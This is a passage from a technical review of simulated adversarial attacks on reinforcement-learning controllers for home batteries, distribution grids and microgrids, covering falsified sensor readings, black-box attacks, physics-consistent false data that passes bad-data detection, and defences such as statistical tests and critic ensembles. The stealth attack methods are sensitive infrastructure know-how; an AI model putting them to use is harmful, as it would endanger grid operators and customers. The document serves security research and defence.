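Reversing almost every command did far less harm than the targeted attack. The agent's usual commands run in the same direction for several hours at a time, so the reversed ones do too, and once the battery is full, further charging commands have no effect. Broda-Milian therefore tried pushing the agent towards charging in one hour and discharging in the next. This increased the harm to the continuous agent, but the discrete agent was harder to steer this way, and the share of its commands that changed fell from 62% to 36%.

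The score of 1.24 also came from an attack that could use readings no real meter would give. CityLearn scales solar output and net consumption badly, so a uniform budget of 5% lets the attacker misstate each by about 44 kWh in one hour, while the household's ordinary load varies over a range of only about 7 kWh.

### A version that is harder to detect

To make the attack less obvious, the researchers lowered the budget to 0.03, which lets the attacker misstate the temperature by 0.8 °C, the state of charge by three percentage points, the load by 0.2 kWh and the price by one cent per kWh. The attack did not change the time or the solar output, and it changed net consumption only slightly. It also kept every reading within its normal range, so sunlight, for example, never became negative. The range restriction alone removed more than a third of the adversarial regret.

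The attack raised the continuous agent's consumption score by 0.085. It raised the score of a second continuous agent, trained with the same algorithm as the discrete one, by 0.104, and the discrete agent's score by only 0.025. The scores started near 0.88, so energy use rose by about 10%, 12% and 3% respectively. If a house would draw 5,000 kWh a year without a battery, an unattacked agent would save it about 600 kWh. The attack would reduce that saving by 425 or 520 kWh for the continuous agents, but by only 125 kWh for the discrete one.

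The effect on peaks is less certain. Broda-Milian writes that the attack did not push consumption, cost or daily peaks above 1.0. But Broda-Milian and colleagues report that the attack raised the first continuous agent's peak score by 0.273, which would take the score to about 1.16 if it started near the discrete agent's 0.89.

### Why a menu of commands helped

The researchers attribute the discrete agent's resistance to attack to its limited set of actions, because both continuous agents were more vulnerable regardless of the training algorithm. The comparison is imperfect because the second continuous agent needed a different reward and 80 times as many training runs to reach a similar consumption score.

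A likely explanation is that a continuous command shifts slightly with every change in the inputs, and the attack adds these shifts together, while a discrete command stays the same until another command's rating overtakes it. Under the hard-to-detect attack, 61% of the discrete agent's commands did not change. The discrete agent was not better protected on every measure. Its ramping worsened by 0.142, compared with 0.123 and 0.156 for the continuous agents.

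Equipment that can only be on or off, such as some air conditioners, water heaters and vehicle chargers, would probably fare worse, because a wrong command can't be close to the correct one. Broda-Milian expects the share of changed commands to translate directly into extra consumption for such devices.

### Two tests for false readings

The researchers checked whether a defender could detect the falsified data statistically. They used the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far apart two sets of observations are:

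MMD = ‖ average of f(x) over the true observations − average of f(x′) over the false ones ‖

The function f converts each observation into a long list of features, so two sets can differ even if their ordinary averages match. To see how large the discrepancy gets by chance, the researchers randomly split each day's 24 true observations into two groups of 12, and repeated this 100 times over the whole year.

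A test on the readings themselves did not detect the attack with ε = 0.03, because the discrepancy was below all 100 chance values. The same test on hour-to-hour changes in the readings clearly separated the false data from the true data.

Hourly changes reveal the attack because it sets each hour's errors without regard to the previous hour's. If it raises the temperature reading by 0.8 °C at noon and lowers it by 0.8 °C at one o'clock, it adds an error of 1.6 °C to the change between them. On average, the false temperature series changed about one and a half times as much from hour to hour as the true one. Comparing forecasts with later readings provides another check. An attacker may raise a forecast and then lower the reading it predicted, which increases the apparent forecast error by up to twice the budget. The attack increased the average error of the temperature forecasts by 0.75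 °C.

Detection would be harder in a real house than in these tests, which compared a full year of false data with the true data for the same year. A defender would have only past records, and weather and habits change. Single hours revealed little, because 97.6% of the false hourly changes were within the normal range. A future attack could also limit each error based on the previous one. *Charging Ahead* (2024), a study of vehicle-charging stations, reports that detectors developed on hand-made false reports may fail against more sophisticated attacks.

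### Attacks without the agent's weights

For the black-box attack, Broda-Milian and colleagues trained a substitute network on a year of the agent's records, added the charge-or-discharge layer, and computed the false reading with a single gradient step. Inkawhich, Chen and Li published the basic method in 2020. Repeated smaller steps worked less well because they fitted the false reading too closely to the substitute, whose errors differ from the real agent's.

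With a budget of 0.05, this attack harmed the discrete agent about as much as the weaker of the two untargeted white-box attacks. It needed a budget of about 0.13 to cancel the agent's entire energy saving, which is enough to misstate the battery's charge by 13 percentage points and the temperature by about 3.5 °C. The continuous agents lost their savings at budgets of about 0.05 and 0.06. Random errors had no significant effect on consumption, even at 0.2.

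The researchers found that attacks with budgets above 0.03 were statistically detectable, and every budget that cancelled the savings was above that level. In this house, a black-box attacker would therefore have to accept a smaller effect or risk detection.

Adversarial training of the discrete agent against a learned attacker cut the extra harm from the grouped black-box attack by more than half. But the retrained agent used more energy in normal operation, enough that it still used more than the ordinary agent when both faced an untargeted white-box attack.

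### Energy, bills and the missing network

These results provide little evidence about the effect of false prices. The two main agents learned from a reward that penalised energy drawn from the grid regardless of its price, so the price inputs may have had little influence on their actions. An agent trained to reduce the bill could be much more sensitive to a reversed price forecast. Extra energy use is also a poor measure of extra cost, since a kilowatt-hour can be cheap at night and expensive in the evening.

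The attacks also altered many inputs at once, so it is impossible to tell from the scores whether changes to price, forecasts or state of charge did the most damage. An analysis in the thesis gives some indirect evidence, as state of charge and present load were among the discrete agent's three most influential inputs. State of charge also affected detection, since one untargeted attack failed the test on the readings but passed easily when Broda-Milian left out the state of charge. That reading can differ both because the attacker falsifies it and because wrong commands leave the real battery at a different level.

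CityLearn also doesn't model lines or voltages, so it cannot test whether doubling the daily peaks of thousands of houses at once would overload a grid. Measuring the fall in an agent's reward cannot replace such a test, because in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026), the attack that reduced reward the most was not the one that broke the most voltage limits. CityLearn can simulate power cuts, during which a house depends on its own battery and solar panels, but in these experiments the grid was always available.

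No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have separated the effects of price, forecast and charge inputs on a learned agent that manages home energy or vehicle charging. Gun, Wang and Jafarigiv (2026) come close by falsifying only the state of charge and power that some electric vehicles report, but they attack a coordinator that uses an explicit model of the fleet, not a trained network. *PHANTOM* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to generate attacks on vehicle charging. *PEARL*, by Haque, Rahman and colleagues, does the same for smart homes, where false sensor data can raise energy spending. Kortmann and Cramer isolate the price forecast, but an optimiser then makes the schedule.

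The CityLearn experiment could be adapted to fill this gap. Broda-Milian's version of projected gradient descent accepts a separate budget for each input, so a researcher could set every budget but one to zero and rerun the simulated year, attacking price, forecasts and state of charge in turn. The agent would first need to be retrained with a reward that includes the electricity bill.

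## Simulated attacks on dispatch agents, measured by voltages and line loads

To test whether false readings cause the agent to break physical limits, researchers have to run it on a simulated network where its commands change voltages and line loads, which they do not in CityLearn.

### How commands become voltages

A network simulator represents a grid as connection points, called buses, joined by lines and transformers. At each time step it takes the power that generators, batteries and customers feed in or draw, and calculates the voltage at every bus. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, uses the standard equations for alternating current. For each bus i,

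P(i) = V(i) · Σ V(j) · [G(i,j) · cos(θ(i) − θ(j)) + B(i,j) · sin(θ(i) − θ(j))]

Q(i) = V(i) · Σ V(j) · [G(i,j) · sin(θ(i) − θ(j)) − B(i,j) · cos(θ(i) − θ(j))]

P is the real power fed in at the bus, and Q is the reactive power, which does no useful work but affects the voltage. V is the voltage magnitude and θ is its phase angle. G and B describe the electrical connection between two buses, and the sum covers bus i and every bus joined to it.

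The simulator calculates the voltages from the given powers. It starts from a guess, checks how far the equations are from balancing, corrects the guess and repeats until the error is negligible. It then uses the voltages to calculate the current in every line. If the calculation does not converge, the grid may be unable to carry that much power, so researchers usually count this as a failure and penalise it heavily.

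Engineers state voltages in per unit, as a multiple of the nominal value. On a 20 kV network, 1.05 per unit is 21 kV. Zhang requires every bus voltage to stay between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit, and every line and transformer to carry no more than 100% of its rating.

A hypothetical line shows what one wrong battery command can do. A solar farm and a battery stand at the end of a 20 kV line with a resistance of 4 ohms, and the substation holds its own end at 1.00 per unit. Leaving out reactive power, sending P megawatts towards the substation raises the voltage at the far end by about

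R · P / V² = 4 · P / 20² = 0.01 · P per unit

At noon the solar farm produces 5 MW. If the battery charges at 2 MW, the line carries 3 MW and the voltage at the far end is about 1.03 per unit. If an attack makes the battery discharge at 2 MW instead, the line carries 7 MW and the voltage reaches about 1.07, above the allowed band. Losses rise from about 0.09 MW to nearly 0.5 MW because they grow with the square of the current. In the evening, when demand is high, an attack that makes the battery charge lowers the voltage and adds to the load on the line.

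### Overvoltage from 5% errors

In an April 2025 talk, Su presented an attack on a learned dispatch agent for an active distribution network, which is a local grid with generators and batteries that its operator can control. With a perturbation budget of 0.05, the highest voltage rose from 1.044 to 1.118 per unit. Losses rose 42%, from 1.39 to 1.98 MWh, and the objective that the agent should minimise rose 56%, from 10.88 to 16.98.

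Before any attack, the agent's highest voltage was already close to the limit, only 0.006 per unit below it if the band ended at 1.05, as Zhang's does. This fits Liu and colleagues' proof that safe policies tend to use up the allowance they have. But the attack raised the highest voltage by 0.074 per unit, so a slightly more cautious agent would still have broken the limit. The resulting voltage of 1.118 is also outside the wider ±10% band that European supply rules generally use.

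At €100 per MWh, the extra 0.59 MWh of losses costs only €59. The 56% rise in the objective does not necessarily mean a 56% higher bill, because an objective can combine energy costs with penalties.

On a real network, overvoltage of this size would probably not last, because solar inverters normally have to disconnect within seconds or tens of seconds once the voltage stays above about 1.10 per unit. This would lower the voltage, but the solar energy they would have produced would be lost. The maximum voltage alone does not show how long the violation lasted or how many buses it reached. Both matter because a brief excursion at one bus may do no harm, while hours of high voltage across a feeder would shorten the life of customers' appliances.

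### Why false charge readings had little effect

Su also found that false readings of solar output, wind output or load were enough to cause the damage, while false state-of-charge readings had almost no effect. This is compatible with an earlier finding by Chen and colleagues that falsifying only customers' demand and renewable output, by up to 5%, was enough to change their agents' commands greatly and push power flows out of the safe range.

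One possible reason is that the power-flow equations include the power a battery is delivering now but not the energy stored in it. To keep the voltage down at noon, an agent has to know how much surplus power the solar panels are producing, and it needs the battery's charge only to check that there is room for the surplus. Zhang's simulated batteries hold 2 MWh and charge at up to 0.5 MW, so a half-full one can charge at full power for about two hours. An error of five percentage points in the charge reading is 0.1 MWh, or 12 minutes of charging, so a sensible agent would give almost the same command at 50% as at 55%. The gradient attack can do little where the command hardly depends on the reading.

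The number of inputs may also matter, because a network has a load at most of its buses but far fewer batteries, and the damage from a gradient attack adds up over the inputs it can change. Clipping could also hide some of the effect of false charge readings, because they cannot cause the battery to overfill or drain if the simulator clips commands using the true charge.

The result probably depends on the measure used. In the CityLearn house, where the agent shifted energy between hours, state of charge was among the three most influential inputs. On a network, a false charge reading could leave a battery empty by evening, when it is needed to support a low voltage. The day's highest voltage, which tends to occur around noon on a sunny feeder, would not reveal that failure. A fair test would also record the lowest voltage and start with batteries nearly full or nearly empty.

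The finding is mildly good news for defenders worried about voltage, because solar output and load are easier to check than state of charge. A solar farm's output can be compared with that of its neighbours, which have similar weather, and the loads along a feeder can be checked against its flow, which has to match their sum.

### Several batteries pushed the same way

Larger networks may have several agents, each controlling its own equipment. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dai, Tan and colleagues (2026) designed an attack for this arrangement. Su's talk included objective values from an earlier version of the work.

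One form of the attack falsifies the readings of a single agent so that its command moves as far as possible from the normal one. If o is what the agent reads and δ is the false amount added to each input, the attacker solves

maximise ‖π(o + δ) − π(o)‖, with no entry of δ larger than ε

The other form falsifies every agent's readings and pushes all the commands in one direction. With d = +1 for more discharging and d = −1 for more charging, this idea can be written as

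maximise d · Σ [πₖ(oₖ + δₖ) − πₖ(oₖ)], summed over all agents k

The common direction matters because voltage responds to the total power on a feeder. Suppose four batteries are at the end of the hypothetical 20 kV line and an attack can shift each by 0.5 MW. If all four shift the same way, the total changes by 2 MW and the voltage by about 0.02 per unit. If each shifts in a random direction, some of the shifts cancel and the total typically changes by only 1 MW. The advantage grows with the square root of the number of batteries, so with a hundred of them the coordinated attack would shift ten times as much power as the random one.

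Dai and colleagues found that their attack did more harm than random noise or the fast gradient sign method. Random noise is weak because it barely changes each command and the changes partly cancel out. The gradient method changes each command efficiently, but if it treats the agents separately, it may make one battery charge more while its neighbour charges less.

Even small false amounts significantly increased losses and caused overvoltage, whether the attack continued or lasted a single step. The single-step result differs from the cost studies. In the CityLearn house, one wrong command added almost nothing to the cost because later commands could make up for it. A voltage limit applies at every moment, so a correct command in the next step ends the violation but does not undo it.

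As a defence, Dai and colleagues propose adding a term called gradient leveling regularization to the training objective. Judging by its name, the term acts on the gradients that the attack exploits. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* instead trains the agent directly on readings falsified by projected gradient descent. Both papers report that the trained agents withstand attack much better. Neither approach guarantees protection against attacks that the designers did not train against.

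### A line overloaded for eight hours

Chen and colleagues were among the first to measure how an attacked agent affects a grid. Their agents set the real and reactive power of generators and batteries on 6-bus and 39-bus test grids. The attacker could query the agents but did not know their weights.

Besides an attack that simply distorts the commands, they tried to steer the grid towards a state of the attacker's choosing:

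minimise Σ d(s(t), s_target(t)) over the false amounts δ(1), …, δ(T)

Here d is a distance and s_target is the state the attacker wants. Solving this over a whole day requires a model of how the grid changes from hour to hour. Chen and colleagues avoided needing one by attacking one step at a time and targeting a single line or bus.

On the 6-bus grid, the attack targeted the line between buses 3 and 6. The false readings made the agent charge the battery at bus 6 during peak load and give a generator an unsafe command. The line was over its limit for more than 8 of the 24 hours.

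This is one of the few published durations, and an eight-hour overload is more serious than a momentary peak. Lines heat up gradually, so most can carry a modest overload for a short time, but eight hours would be long enough for a conductor to reach its full temperature and sag. An operator would also have time to act, but the simulation included neither an operator nor a relay to disconnect the line. A real battery would stop charging when full, so the overload could last eight hours only if the battery was large or charged slowly, or if the generator contributed.

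Chen and colleagues reported the overload but no financial cost. Their reward combined energy losses, overloaded lines and voltage violations, but not electricity price. Charging at peak load is usually expensive, so the command that overloaded the line could also have raised the bill, but the experiment cannot show by how much.

### Learned agents and a model-based controller

Chen and colleagues trained their agents with the standard algorithms proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and advantage actor-critic (A2C). They compared these agents with model predictive control, a conventional method that repeatedly optimises over the coming hours using an explicit model of the grid. The perturbation budget was 0.05. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the reward over 200 test samples. Higher rewards are better, and the maximum is zero.

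| Grid and controller | No attack | Random errors | Attack that distorts commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-bus, model predictive control | −0.67 ± 0.9 | −0.71 ± 0.9 | −0.73 ± 0.9 |
| 6-bus, PPO agent | −0.13 ± 1.2 | −3.11 ± 4.2 | −5.91 ± 5.0 |
| 6-bus, A2C agent | −0.31 ± 0.6 | −0.76 ± 1.1 | −3.06 ± 1.4 |
| 39-bus, model predictive control | −1.41 ± 0.7 | −1.55 ± 0.8 | −2.44 ± 0.9 |
| 39-bus, PPO agent | −2.91 ± 1.1 | −1.72 ± 1.8 | −15.44 ± 12.5 |
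| 39-bus, A2C agent | −1.42 ± 1.0 | −2.22 ± 2.1 | −8.21 ± 6.1 |

Both learned agents beat the conventional controller on the 6-bus grid when there was no attack, but they did far worse under attack. The false data barely affected the controller on that grid. On the 39-bus grid, the controller's penalty rose by 73%, while the learned agents' penalties rose more than fivefold.

The rewards vary widely. The attacked PPO agent averaged a reward of −15.44 on the 39-bus grid with a standard deviation of 12.5, so the attack must have done little in some samples and a great deal in others. A few failures could account for much of the average, because Chen and colleagues imposed a large penalty whenever the power-flow calculation did not converge. The reward alone does not show whether a grid ran slightly badly all day or ran well until it collapsed.

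On the 39-bus grid, random errors improved the PPO agent's reward from −2.91 to −1.72. Such errors should not help a well-trained agent, so this one had probably not learned the task very well. This is another reason not to read much into small differences in the table.

The targeted attack on a line gave a narrower gap between the PPO agent and model predictive control. On the 6-bus grid, the line averaged 0.03 below its limit on a normalised scale with the attacked PPO agent (standard deviation 0.07) and 0.09 below with model predictive control (standard deviation 0.08). If these distances are roughly normally distributed, the line was over its limit in about a third of the samples with the agent and about one in eight with the controller. The same calculation for the 39-bus grid gives about 31% and 26%, so the controller was only slightly safer there.

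The comparison is also uneven in both directions. The controller used the DC approximation, a simplified model that treats every voltage as equal to its nominal value. It could therefore plan for line loads but not for voltages, although the task was voltage regulation. However, the attack estimates slopes from tiny changes in each reading, which suits a smooth neural network better than the controller's optimiser, whose schedule may stay constant over a range of inputs and then jump. An attack designed for the optimiser might have done more damage.

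Some commands were harder to change than others. On the 39-bus grid, the attack hardly affected the A2C agent's real power commands for two of the generators. Chen and colleagues suggest that designers could use such cases to learn which equipment needs extra protection.

### False readings that fit the grid

The attacks so far limit the size of each error but do not require the errors to agree with one another. The consistency check that grid operators run, called bad-data detection, estimates the voltages from all the measurements together and then computes

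residual = ‖z − h(x̂)‖

where z is the set of measurements, x̂ is the estimated state of the grid, and h gives the measurements that this state would produce. A large residual triggers an alarm.

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Constrained Vulnerability Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based SCOPF*, built an attack that passes this check. They targeted an agent trained for security-constrained optimal power flow (SCOPF), which means finding the cheapest way to run a grid while keeping it within its limits even if a line or generator fails. Their premise is that an attack stays hidden only if the false observations obey the grid's physical constraints.

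On the hypothetical 20 kV line, an attacker might want the agent to read 4 MW of solar output instead of 5 MW. With the battery idle, the true voltage at the far end is about 1.05 per unit. A false solar reading alone would contradict both the line meter, which shows 5 MW, and the voltage reading, so the attacker must also report 4 MW on the line and 1.04 per unit. The three readings are then consistent with each other, and the residual stays small. Because the line appears to have room for another megawatt, the agent may discharge the battery, which pushes the true voltage to about 1.06 per unit.

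Finding such a set of readings is harder on a full network because the equations are nonlinear, and an attacker cannot simply shift each reading by ε and keep the result. Zeng and colleagues designed a constructor function that accounts for the constraints, then searched for a damaging attack using unconstrained optimisation. Ordinary gradient methods can carry out this search because the attacker can vary the function's inputs freely.

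The physical constraints make the attack harder to detect but also harder to carry out, because the attacker has to know the network's layout and control every measurement that would otherwise reveal the attack. This may not be much of an obstacle at a small site with three meters on one local network, but it is a demanding requirement for a transmission grid with sensors in many substations.

Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on winning entries from three Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, held in 2019 and 2020. They report that it evaded bad-data detection and severely affected grid operation. This result is more informative than an attack on an agent the attackers trained themselves, because the winners had already beaten many other designs at keeping a grid running.

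### When an overload can bring the grid down

In these competitions, an agent keeps a simulated transmission grid running as demand changes, mostly by switching lines and rearranging connections within substations. These agents are not strictly dispatch agents, but they are related and useful here because the simulator, Grid2Op, includes a simple form of protection that disconnects lines that stay overloaded. The power then shifts to other lines, which may overload in turn until the whole grid fails.

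Chen and colleagues attacked an agent they had trained for this task. The attack cut its average reward from 202 to 42 and the average time it kept the grid running from 17.9 steps to 4.9. But the agent was weak even without the attack. Its survival time then had a standard deviation of 138 steps, so a few long runs must have accounted for much of the 17.9-step average.

A stronger agent performed much better under a similar attack. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) ran a published agent on a 14-bus grid for up to 8,064 five-minute steps, or 28 days. Like Chen and colleagues, they estimated the slopes by querying the agent, and they let the attack change each reading by up to 10%. The agent kept more than 90% of its reward and its survival time. The attack changed fewer than 2 decisions per 1,000, and the new decisions were fairly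 similar to the originals.

Tjhay and colleagues then trained a second program to attack the first. It learned when to attack and which kind of false data to use. It cut both reward and survival time to below 30% of normal by changing about 53 of every 1,000 decisions, or about 15 a day.

This is the opposite of the CityLearn result, where changing 99% of the commands did little harm and timing the attack did not help. When a grid is near its limits, a few wrong decisions at the wrong time can end the run, whereas a house with an unlimited grid connection has no such point of failure to attack.

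Besides its advantage in timing, the learned attacker could replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number, which the gradient attack could not do. But an operator would be more likely to notice a line whose reported load suddenly dropped to zero. *Impact Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Wide-Area Microgrid Control* (2025) found the same trade-off in an islanded microgrid, where large sensor attacks were easier for operators to detect, while subtle ones degraded control and escaped conventional monitoring.

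When Tjhay and colleagues introduced random errors in up to 80% of steps, the agent usually kept over 90% of its reward but took more actions to earn it. Extra switching wears equipment and can cost money, so counting only grid failures would understate the damage.

The agent sometimes recovered. In one run under the learned attacker, the grid took about 20 steps (an hour and 40 minutes) after a large deviation to return to the state it would have had without an attack. Later in the same run, it took about 200 steps (nearly 17 hours) to come close to that state after a smaller deviation.

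### What a human operator could catch

Tjhay and colleagues describe the agent as an adviser to a human dispatcher, who sees the recommended action with its predicted effect and the agent's confidence, then accepts it, requests more information or looks for another action. The dispatcher can also run a separate power-flow calculation. The simulated attacks included no such review, and the agent's choices took effect directly.

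If the screen showed the true load, a dispatcher would probably reject a command to charge a battery at peak load on a line that was already full. But the recommendation will look reasonable if the screen shows the same false readings the agent received, and a power-flow calculation based on those readings will be consistent with it. The dispatcher helps most when some information comes from another source, such as a telephone call from a substation or an alarm from a relay. A dispatcher could review fifteen altered decisions a day but would not have time to approve every command that a distribution agent sends to hundreds of devices.

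### Handing control to an optimiser

Zhang proposes an automatic version of this check. The larger of Zhang's two networks is a low-voltage feeder with 907 buses, on which the agent controls 102 generators, 13 batteries and other equipment. Clipping keeps each device within its own limits, but it does not protect the network. Voltages and line loads depend on all the devices together, so a set of commands that every device can carry out may still overload a line. Zhang therefore checks the network limits after the power-flow calculation and adds up the violations:

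constraint cost = w₁ · (voltage outside the band) + w₂ · (loading above 100%) + w₃ · (1 if the calculation fails)

The default weights are 1,000 for the first two terms and 1,000,000 for the third. Operating cost, which covers purchased energy, generation and losses, is a separate total, so readers can see whether an agent saves money by breaking limits.

Even without an attack, the trained agent left some violations. Doubling the weight on voltage halved the voltage violations but raised total overloading from 5.6 to 9.1 percentage points. A model predictive controller given the same task offline broke no limits and had a slightly better reward. An attack on such an agent adds to existing violations, so a study that reports only the results under attack will overstate the harm.

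Zhang trains several copies of the critic, the network that estimates future reward, to detect inputs the agent may handle badly. The copies' estimates tend to diverge when an input is unfamiliar, and if the difference passes a threshold, a conventional optimiser takes over. Zhang sets the threshold using test cases in which the agent performed noticeably worse than a reference policy.

Zhang tested this score against falsified voltages, line loads, equipment readings and power exchanged with the main grid, with a budget of 0.1. The white-box attack used projected gradient descent to lower the critic's estimate of reward, raise its estimate of constraint cost, or both. The black-box attack used a cheaper way to estimate slopes than changing one input at a time. It shifts all the inputs at once in a random direction u, then in the opposite direction, and averages over K such probes:

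slope estimate = (1/K) · Σ [f(o + ζu) − f(o − ζu)] / (2ζ) · u

Here f is the attacker's objective, which is the critic's estimate of future loss, and ζ is the size of the probe. The number of queries no longer has to grow with the number of inputs, which matters on a network with 907 buses. But someone who can query the commands of a controller in service would not normally be able to see the critic's estimate.

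The critics' disagreement generally rose as the attack took more steps, most clearly for the white-box version. Across a broader mix of unusual conditions, including sensor noise, unfamiliar weather and load surges, their disagreement score was higher for an abnormal episode than for a normal one about 98% of the time. Simpler statistical detectors did almost as well, at 97% to 98%. But the critics' disagreement also tracked the harm. Its rank correlation with the lost reward was 0.61, compared with −0.22 for one of the simpler detectors, a mixture of normal distributions.

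An attacker who knows about the critics could search for false readings that do damage while keeping the critics' disagreement low. Zhang's attacks target only reward and constraint cost, so they do not test this. The handover is also vulnerable because the optimiser starts from the grid state reported by the sensors. If those readings are false, the optimiser applies the voltage and line limits to the wrong state, and the real grid may still violate them.

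## Simulated attacks on microgrid and multi-energy schedulers

Researchers have mostly simulated attacks on schedulers for microgrids connected to the main grid. These microgrids can buy power to cover any shortfall caused by a wrong schedule, so the results mainly show how much the mistakes cost.

### False heat demand at a connected site

Li and colleagues simulated a site that supplies electricity, gas and heat. It has a wind turbine, a gas turbine that produces electricity and heat, an electric boiler, a plant that turns electricity into gas, a 200 kWh battery and a 180 kWh heat store. It also buys gas and up to 1,000 kW of electricity from outside networks. Every hour, an agent trained with the soft actor-critic algorithm sets the gas turbine, the boiler, the electricity-to-gas plant and the prices customers pay.

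The attack changes one of the agent's nine inputs, the heat demand. The site calculates this demand from the indoor temperature, and the attacker raises the temperature reading gradually:

false temperature = true temperature × [1 + λ · (1 − e^(−a(t − t₀)))]

The error is zero when the attack starts at t₀ and then climbs towards a fraction λ of the true temperature, at a speed set by a. With λ = 0.1, a room at 21 °C would eventually read 23.1 °C. The site calculates how much heat it would take to keep the building at the reported temperature, so a high reading makes it overestimate the demand, whereas a thermostat would heat less. Li and colleagues give no numerical values for λ and a, so the damage can't be related to the size of the error.

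They measured one day's profit with and without the heat store, and with and without flexible demand, in which customers shift or reduce their energy use when prices change.

| Site | Profit, no attack (yuan) | Profit under attack (yuan) | Loss | Loss with a protected agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat store and flexible demand | 8,746 | 8,147 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| Heat store only | 7,912 | 7,512 | 5.1% | Under 0.1% |
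| Flexible demand only | 7,742 | 6,797 | 12.2% | Under 0.1% |
| Neither | 7,068 | 6,351 | 10.1% | Under 0.1% |

During the attack, the boiler produced much more heat and the gas turbine ran less. The site therefore needed more electricity but generated less, and the power grid could make up the difference.

The heating side resembles an islanded microgrid because no outside network supplies heat, so the turbine, boiler and heat store must together match the demand. This may be why removing the heat store raised the cost of the attack from 599 to 945 yuan. Readings that understated the heat demand could have left the buildings cold, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

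The unprotected agent may also have been easy to attack. The protected agent earned 2.7% more even without an attack, and 9% more at the site with flexible demand but no heat store. Protective training usually reduces normal performance somewhat, as it did for the CityLearn battery, so the unprotected agent had probably not learned its task fully. Li and colleagues report that protection improves economic performance under attack by 10%, or 788 yuan at the fully equipped site, but the protected agent already earned 236 yuan more there without an attack.

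### Voltage collapse on a connected feeder

A microgrid can draw missing energy from the main grid and still have local voltages outside their limits. In *Adversarially Robust Reinforcement Learning for Energy Management in Microgrids with Voltage Regulation*, Domínguez, Zhou and Liang (2026) simulated household solar panels and batteries on a 4.16 kV test feeder with 123 nodes. Their agent, trained with PPO, observed only the total real and reactive power from local generation and the total real and reactive load. The attack added an independent random error of up to 0.05 to each of these four values at every step. The attack did not alter prices or state of charge.

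With the unprotected agent, 124 of 132 buses (93.94%) had voltages outside the band of 0.95 to 1.05 per unit. The total shortfall was about 44 per unit, so the failing buses were on average about 0.36 per unit below the limit, and a few were close to zero.

The false readings probably had little to do with these poor results. Domínguez and colleagues report no run of this agent without the errors for comparison. More than 90% of buses were already out of range at the first checkpoint, before the agent had learned anything, and 1,000 rounds of training did not improve this. The agent also trained with the same kind of errors, so they were familiar to it.

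The form of the commands is a more likely cause of the failure. The failing agent set each battery's real power directly. A second agent, trained with the same algorithm, made small, clipped adjustments to real and reactive power and left no bus out of range under the same errors. Even with protective training, the first agent still had 93.94% of buses out of range.

When the batteries were idle, every voltage stayed within the band, so the agent's commands must have caused the collapse, presumably by charging the batteries at too high a power. On a real feeder, the inverters would probably end the collapse by disconnecting automatically, because the feeder could operate without the batteries. Domínguez and colleagues report neither the cost of the attack nor the amount of unserved energy.

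### A program that searches for costly readings

An operator could also use reinforcement learning to find weaknesses before an attacker does. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Penetration Testing of a Microgrid Control Algorithm*, Neal, Dagdougui and colleagues (2020) trained a program to find harmful inputs to a microgrid controller. The controller used a form of model predictive control, not a neural network. Every hour, it planned the next 24 hours using an exact optimiser and perfect forecasts of load, solar output and prices.

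The simulated microgrid had solar panels, a battery, three households and a grid connection. The controller could only switch the battery on or off. When it was on, the battery absorbed the whole solar surplus or covered the whole shortfall; otherwise the grid did. The battery had to stay between 75% and 100% full to keep a reserve for emergencies.

The tester could falsify only the state of charge. If b is the true charge and *a* is the false amount added to it, the problem is

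choose *a* to maximise cost(schedule that the optimiser picks for a charge of b + *a*)

Finding an exact solution to this is hard because each candidate value of *a* requires solving a complete scheduling problem. Neal and colleagues therefore let the tester learn by trial and error over 1,000 simulated two-day periods. Its reward each hour was the microgrid's electricity cost for that hour. The table shows the average cost over two days.

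| Charge at start | No attack | Reading within 5% of the true charge | Any reading from 75% to 100% | Average true charge under the unrestricted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | $3.62 | $3.95 | $4.13 | 80% |
| 80% | $2.74 | $3.41 | $3.83 | 83% |
| 85% | $2.48 | $2.97 | $4.41 | 90% |
| 90% | $1.87 | $2.47 | $4.60 | 95% |
| 95% | $1.58 | $1.74 | $4.65 | 100% |
| 100% | $1.06 | $1.45 | $4.75 | 100% |

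The tester learned to report a battery charge close to 75%. The controller then had no energy it was allowed to use, so it bought from the grid in the evening while the battery stayed nearly full. Costs rose by 9% to 36% when the false reading had to stay within 5% of the truth, and by 14% to 348% without that restriction.

The 348% amounts to only $3.69 over two days, or about 60 cents per household per day. Much of that was recoverable, because the battery was still full at the end. Without an attack, starting with the battery full instead of at 75% saved $2.56, which is roughly what the unused energy was worth.

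Neal and colleagues describe the result as intuitive, and the tester's reward helps to explain it. The tester was rewarded only for raising costs. A reading that was too high could have made the controller use up the emergency reserve, but this would have reduced purchases, so the tester would not have been rewarded for it. The attack it found left the site with more energy for a power cut. A tester rewarded for unserved load during an outage might have found the opposite attack.

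On an island, however, a false report of low charge could leave households without power, because the controller would still not discharge the full battery and would have no grid to buy from.

### A corrupted solar forecast

Babayomi and Kim (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Federated Learning for Cyber-Resilient Microgrid Energy Management*, falsified data that a neural network used to forecast a microgrid's solar output. An optimisation step scheduled the storage. Under what they call extreme attack conditions, the forecasts became 58% worse and operating costs rose 16.9%.

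The defence recovered 93.7% of the lost forecasting performance but prevented only 34.7% of the financial loss. A battery schedule can depend heavily on a few hours, so the small remaining errors may have fallen in hours when errors were expensive. A defender who checked only the forecast's average error would have overestimated the financial protection.

### Islanded microgrids

Published attacks on learned controllers in islanded microgrids mostly target faster tasks than scheduling. *Vulnerability Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Distributed Secondary Voltage Control in Microgrids* describes an attack on a 14-bus islanded microgrid with six inverter-connected sources. Several agents cooperated on secondary control, which corrects the voltage deviations left by each inverter's own fast controls. The system worked well in normal conditions, but false measurements and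 altered voltage commands each disrupted the agents' coordination and led to instability.

The islanded microgrid in *Impact Analysis of Adversarial Attacks* relied on a single agent to keep voltage and frequency stable. A grid-connected microgrid would be much less exposed to a loss of frequency control, because the main grid normally holds the frequency steady.

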